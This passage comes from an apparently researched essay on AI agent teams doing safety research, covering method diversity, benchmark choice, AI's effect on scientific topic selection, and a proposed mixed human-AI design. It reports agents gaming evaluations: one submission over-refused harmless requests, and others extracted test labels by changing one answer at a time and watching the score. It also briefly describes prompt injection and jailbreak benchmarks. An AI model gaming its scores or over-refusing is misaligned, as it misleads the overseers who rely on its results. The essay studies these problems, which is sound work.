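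The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers had worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

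The agents mostly stuck to similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. Over a typical run, the variety of methods stayed roughly flat or fell a little while the best score kept rising, and Chen and colleagues conclude that breadth does not track performance. This is weak evidence, because the best score so far can never fall, and it doesn't show how a team that tried a wider range of methods would have done.

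A direct test on jailbreaks is more informative. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one human idea shared by all five agents, and seven with five different human ideas, one per agent. All three groups scored about the same, with the teams without human ideas slightly ahead. The five different ideas widened the search at first, to about 3.7 effective families (1.9 bits) compared with 2.8 (1.5 bits) for a shared idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, or little more than one family.

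In another experiment, on sycophancy and power seeking, agents could test a method only if an AI judge with web search rated it above 60 for surprise. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, on a scale of 1 to 100. Human ideas scored 36 and 41. Part of the rise comes from the surprise requirement itself. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In a separate audit, where another model made up scenarios to provoke these behaviors, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

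The judge also compared each proposal with the literature, not with the team's other proposals. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a thousand ideas can each look novel by that standard and still follow a handful of templates. A sponsor who wants a broad range of ideas therefore has to measure how much the proposals differ from one another.

### Why the two experiments disagree

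Wen and colleagues had one team for each condition, so luck could account for some of the gap between their teams, and the gap might shrink with repetition. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on the same task, and the final scores ranged from 68 to 100.

The problems also differed in how well published methods worked. Those methods did badly on learning from weak labels, so an agent gained by trying something else. Sycophancy already had a usable published remedy, and the agents' initial literature survey would have led them to it. This fits Kitcher's model, in which a second line of work is worth more when the leading one is likely to fail.

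The most important difference is probably how long the variety lasted. The directed agents in the April experiment kept exploring different families. In the August experiment, agents were told to try their human idea first and drop it if something else clearly won, and a leaderboard showed them what was winning. The jailbreak test therefore measured the value of a wide start, and a search that stays wide might still do better.

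When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one sycophancy run, the agents closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23%. So although Zollman's model suggests that communication can make a group settle too early, it isn't clear that hiding the leaderboard would help.

Cai and colleagues mapped the solutions that each run of an agent produced and found that most runs stayed in one region, which they call an "idea basin". To help the agent leave it, they start four new copies at set points in the run and continue with the best one. The copies inherit the files but not the conversation history. Across 13 scored tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter ones, at equal cost. On the 11 tasks where they tested the parts separately, clearing the history without making copies raised the average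 from 0.45 to 0.55. An agent's earlier reasoning seems to keep it in the same region, so a new copy with the same files can be useful.

### Scores that people chose

Both Anthropic experiments measured how varied the agents' methods were on a question people had already picked. An agent got credit for a new way to learn from weak labels, but would have got none for arguing that the set-up is a poor stand-in for supervising superhuman AI. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success. Chen and colleagues add that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves the agents nothing to work on. A team of such agents would probably have done nothing about the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because no pre-release evaluation measured it.

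Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model, and scored it on a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse. When they repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark, almost none of the gains carried over to benchmarks that a team had not seen. In these experiments, what the benchmarks covered mattered far more than how varied the methods were, and people had chosen the benchmarks.

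In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission more than doubled the eventual winner's score, partly by refusing harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this shortcut and installed a check for it, so they rejected the submission. They would have missed a side effect that nobody had thought to check for.

Agents can expose missing questions by accident when they cheat. In the April experiment, one noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Others worked out the correct labels for individual test items by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and each revealed something the score failed to measure. This is probably the closest either experiment came to finding a question the researchers had missed.

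Agents have done worse when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits per paper, and had the original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to the authors' own, but abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, as an institution can when it doesn't have to answer its critics.

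Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's writing. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have come out since. But these agents were given a good question and still switched to a safer version of it, which is a bad sign for letting them choose the question.

### Training a model to range more widely

Most of these experiments change an agent's instructions or surroundings. Developers could also train the model to be less predictable. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (September 2026) did this with two small open models in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*. Before writing a research proposal, the model chooses up to five steps, such as searching the literature, simulating a debate, or finding and reversing an assumption, which resembles dialectical inquiry. It also chooses how far to depart from the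 usual approach at each step. An AI judge then rewards proposals that are feasible, relevant and unlike earlier work.

The training broadened the proposals. When sorted into seven categories by the reason for the research, the smaller model's proposals covered the equivalent of 5.2 categories before training and 6.6 after. A second AI judge compared each proposal with a reconstruction of the project that the US National Science Foundation had funded. It rated the proposal more original in 2.5% of cases before training and 56% after. Making the model's word choices more random gave much smaller gains.

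There is little evidence that these ideas are better. One AI judge supplied the training signal and another measured the result, so the model may have learned what AI judges consider original. Two human annotators agreed with the originality judge about 72% of the time on a sample. Kargupta and colleagues also gave the model the title of a funded project to start from. For "Using AI to Transform Online Video Lectures", it proposed breaking up a recorded lecture with an AI that asks questions and gives hints. The answer is fresh, but the funder had already chosen online lectures as the problem.

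### AI and scientists' choice of topics

Scientists have used AI for decades, so their papers might show whether it narrows what they study. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), analyzed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. A language model identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. The researchers ran the papers through an embedding model, drew batches of AI and non-AI papers, and measured how far each batch extended from its center. The typical AI batch extended 4.63% less than the typical non-AI batch. This figure measures spread, though it is often described as a fall in the number of topics.

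The study by Hao and colleagues also does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. It compared papers that use AI with papers that do not, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they could cluster together while other research carried on as before. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully identify cause and effect. The best explanation they found is that AI use concentrates where data are plentiful. If so, some of the narrowing comes from scientists using AI where it works, and the same scientists might have worked on those topics anyway. Most of the AI in the study is also older machine learning, such as image classifiers, so the result provides little evidence about language models that propose research questions.

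*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses a different design that gives better evidence of causation. In July 2021 scientists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind. The study compared proteins that already had a known structure with those that did not. Basic research on proteins previously without a known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others, so AI moved scientists toward neglected proteins. Hill and Stein found no such shift so far in early drug development.

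These findings are compatible, because an AI tool that needs a lot of data draws people to well-studied subjects, while one that supplies missing data makes neglected subjects easier to study. But researchers already knew that those proteins existed and lacked structures, so AlphaFold helped with known questions that had not been studied rather than revealing new ones.

### People choose the problem, AI looks for solutions

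No published experiment seems to have had human, AI and mixed teams choose research problems under the same conditions. The closest comparison is *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), which studied ideas for new college student products and measured variety as one minus the average similarity between ideas. In one condition, GPT-4o saw students' ideas and had to solve the same problems in a different way, so the problems came from people.

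| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 0.773 |
| Several companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, playing random people such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| Students' problems, GPT-4o's solutions | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make existing ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, a fresh session for each idea | 0.452 |

Using students' problems closed about two thirds of the gap in variety between GPT-4o and the students. Random personas closed more, so variety did not depend on human problems. The last row shows that a model starting over with the same prompt tends to repeat its usual answer, whereas the copies in Cai and colleagues' method start from a large body of unfinished work.

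Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether generating more ideas would make up for the lack of variety. For each of 200 student ideas, they found the closest GPT-4o idea. As the AI pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. That result is hard to interpret because an odd idea may be just as far from other students' ideas. However, potential customers rated the AI ideas higher on average, and an AI idea was seven times as likely as a student's to be in the top tenth. The models tested are also old.

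In alignment research, human direction has not yet raised scores. Besides the jailbreak test, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference. But the researchers were proposing training methods for a given benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether people are better than agents at choosing what to measure.

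People who work with AI can also have trouble pooling what they know. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a trial sprint in which AI helped teams produce material faster than they could evaluate it together. Members worked in private AI sessions, which made it harder to understand one another's work. The trial had no comparison group, but a similar problem appeared in the experiment with the four pilots, where each member held part of the information and most groups never put it together.

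### A mixed team for finding gaps

The design that follows is an inference from separate experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

People with different backgrounds would write separate lists of what the goal requires and what the agenda lacks before seeing any AI suggestions. This order matters because when many researchers consult the same models, they can produce fewer distinct ideas as a group, even if each person's ideas are no worse. AI agents from several companies would then add their own lists, each starting from a different set of papers, a different persona or an assumption to reverse. The sponsor would keep every item and record who proposed it.

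Agents would next run cheap first experiments on many of the neglected questions, which people rarely have time to do. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's model use and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Each agent should get a question and a vague direction, and keep working on it for a fixed period even if another line of work is doing better. Otherwise the team will probably drift toward one approach, as the jailbreak teams did. The agents could still share all their findings with each other.

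People would choose the measures, with several for each question, and someone outside the team would look for what the measures leave out. Every case of an agent cheating would go to that person as evidence of a flaw in the measure. The schedule would need time for people to review the results together, or the agents would produce more than anyone reads.

The evidence is weakest for the value of human lists. Human ideas were more varied than AI ideas in most comparisons, but random personas also produce variety easily, and no one has counted how many important questions each source contributes. The deletion test suggested for dissenters and AI reviewers could measure this if human, AI and mixed teams had the same budget. At $150 an hour for a person and $4 an hour for an agent, $12,000 pays for ten people to work eight hours each, or for 3,000 agent hours before computing costs.
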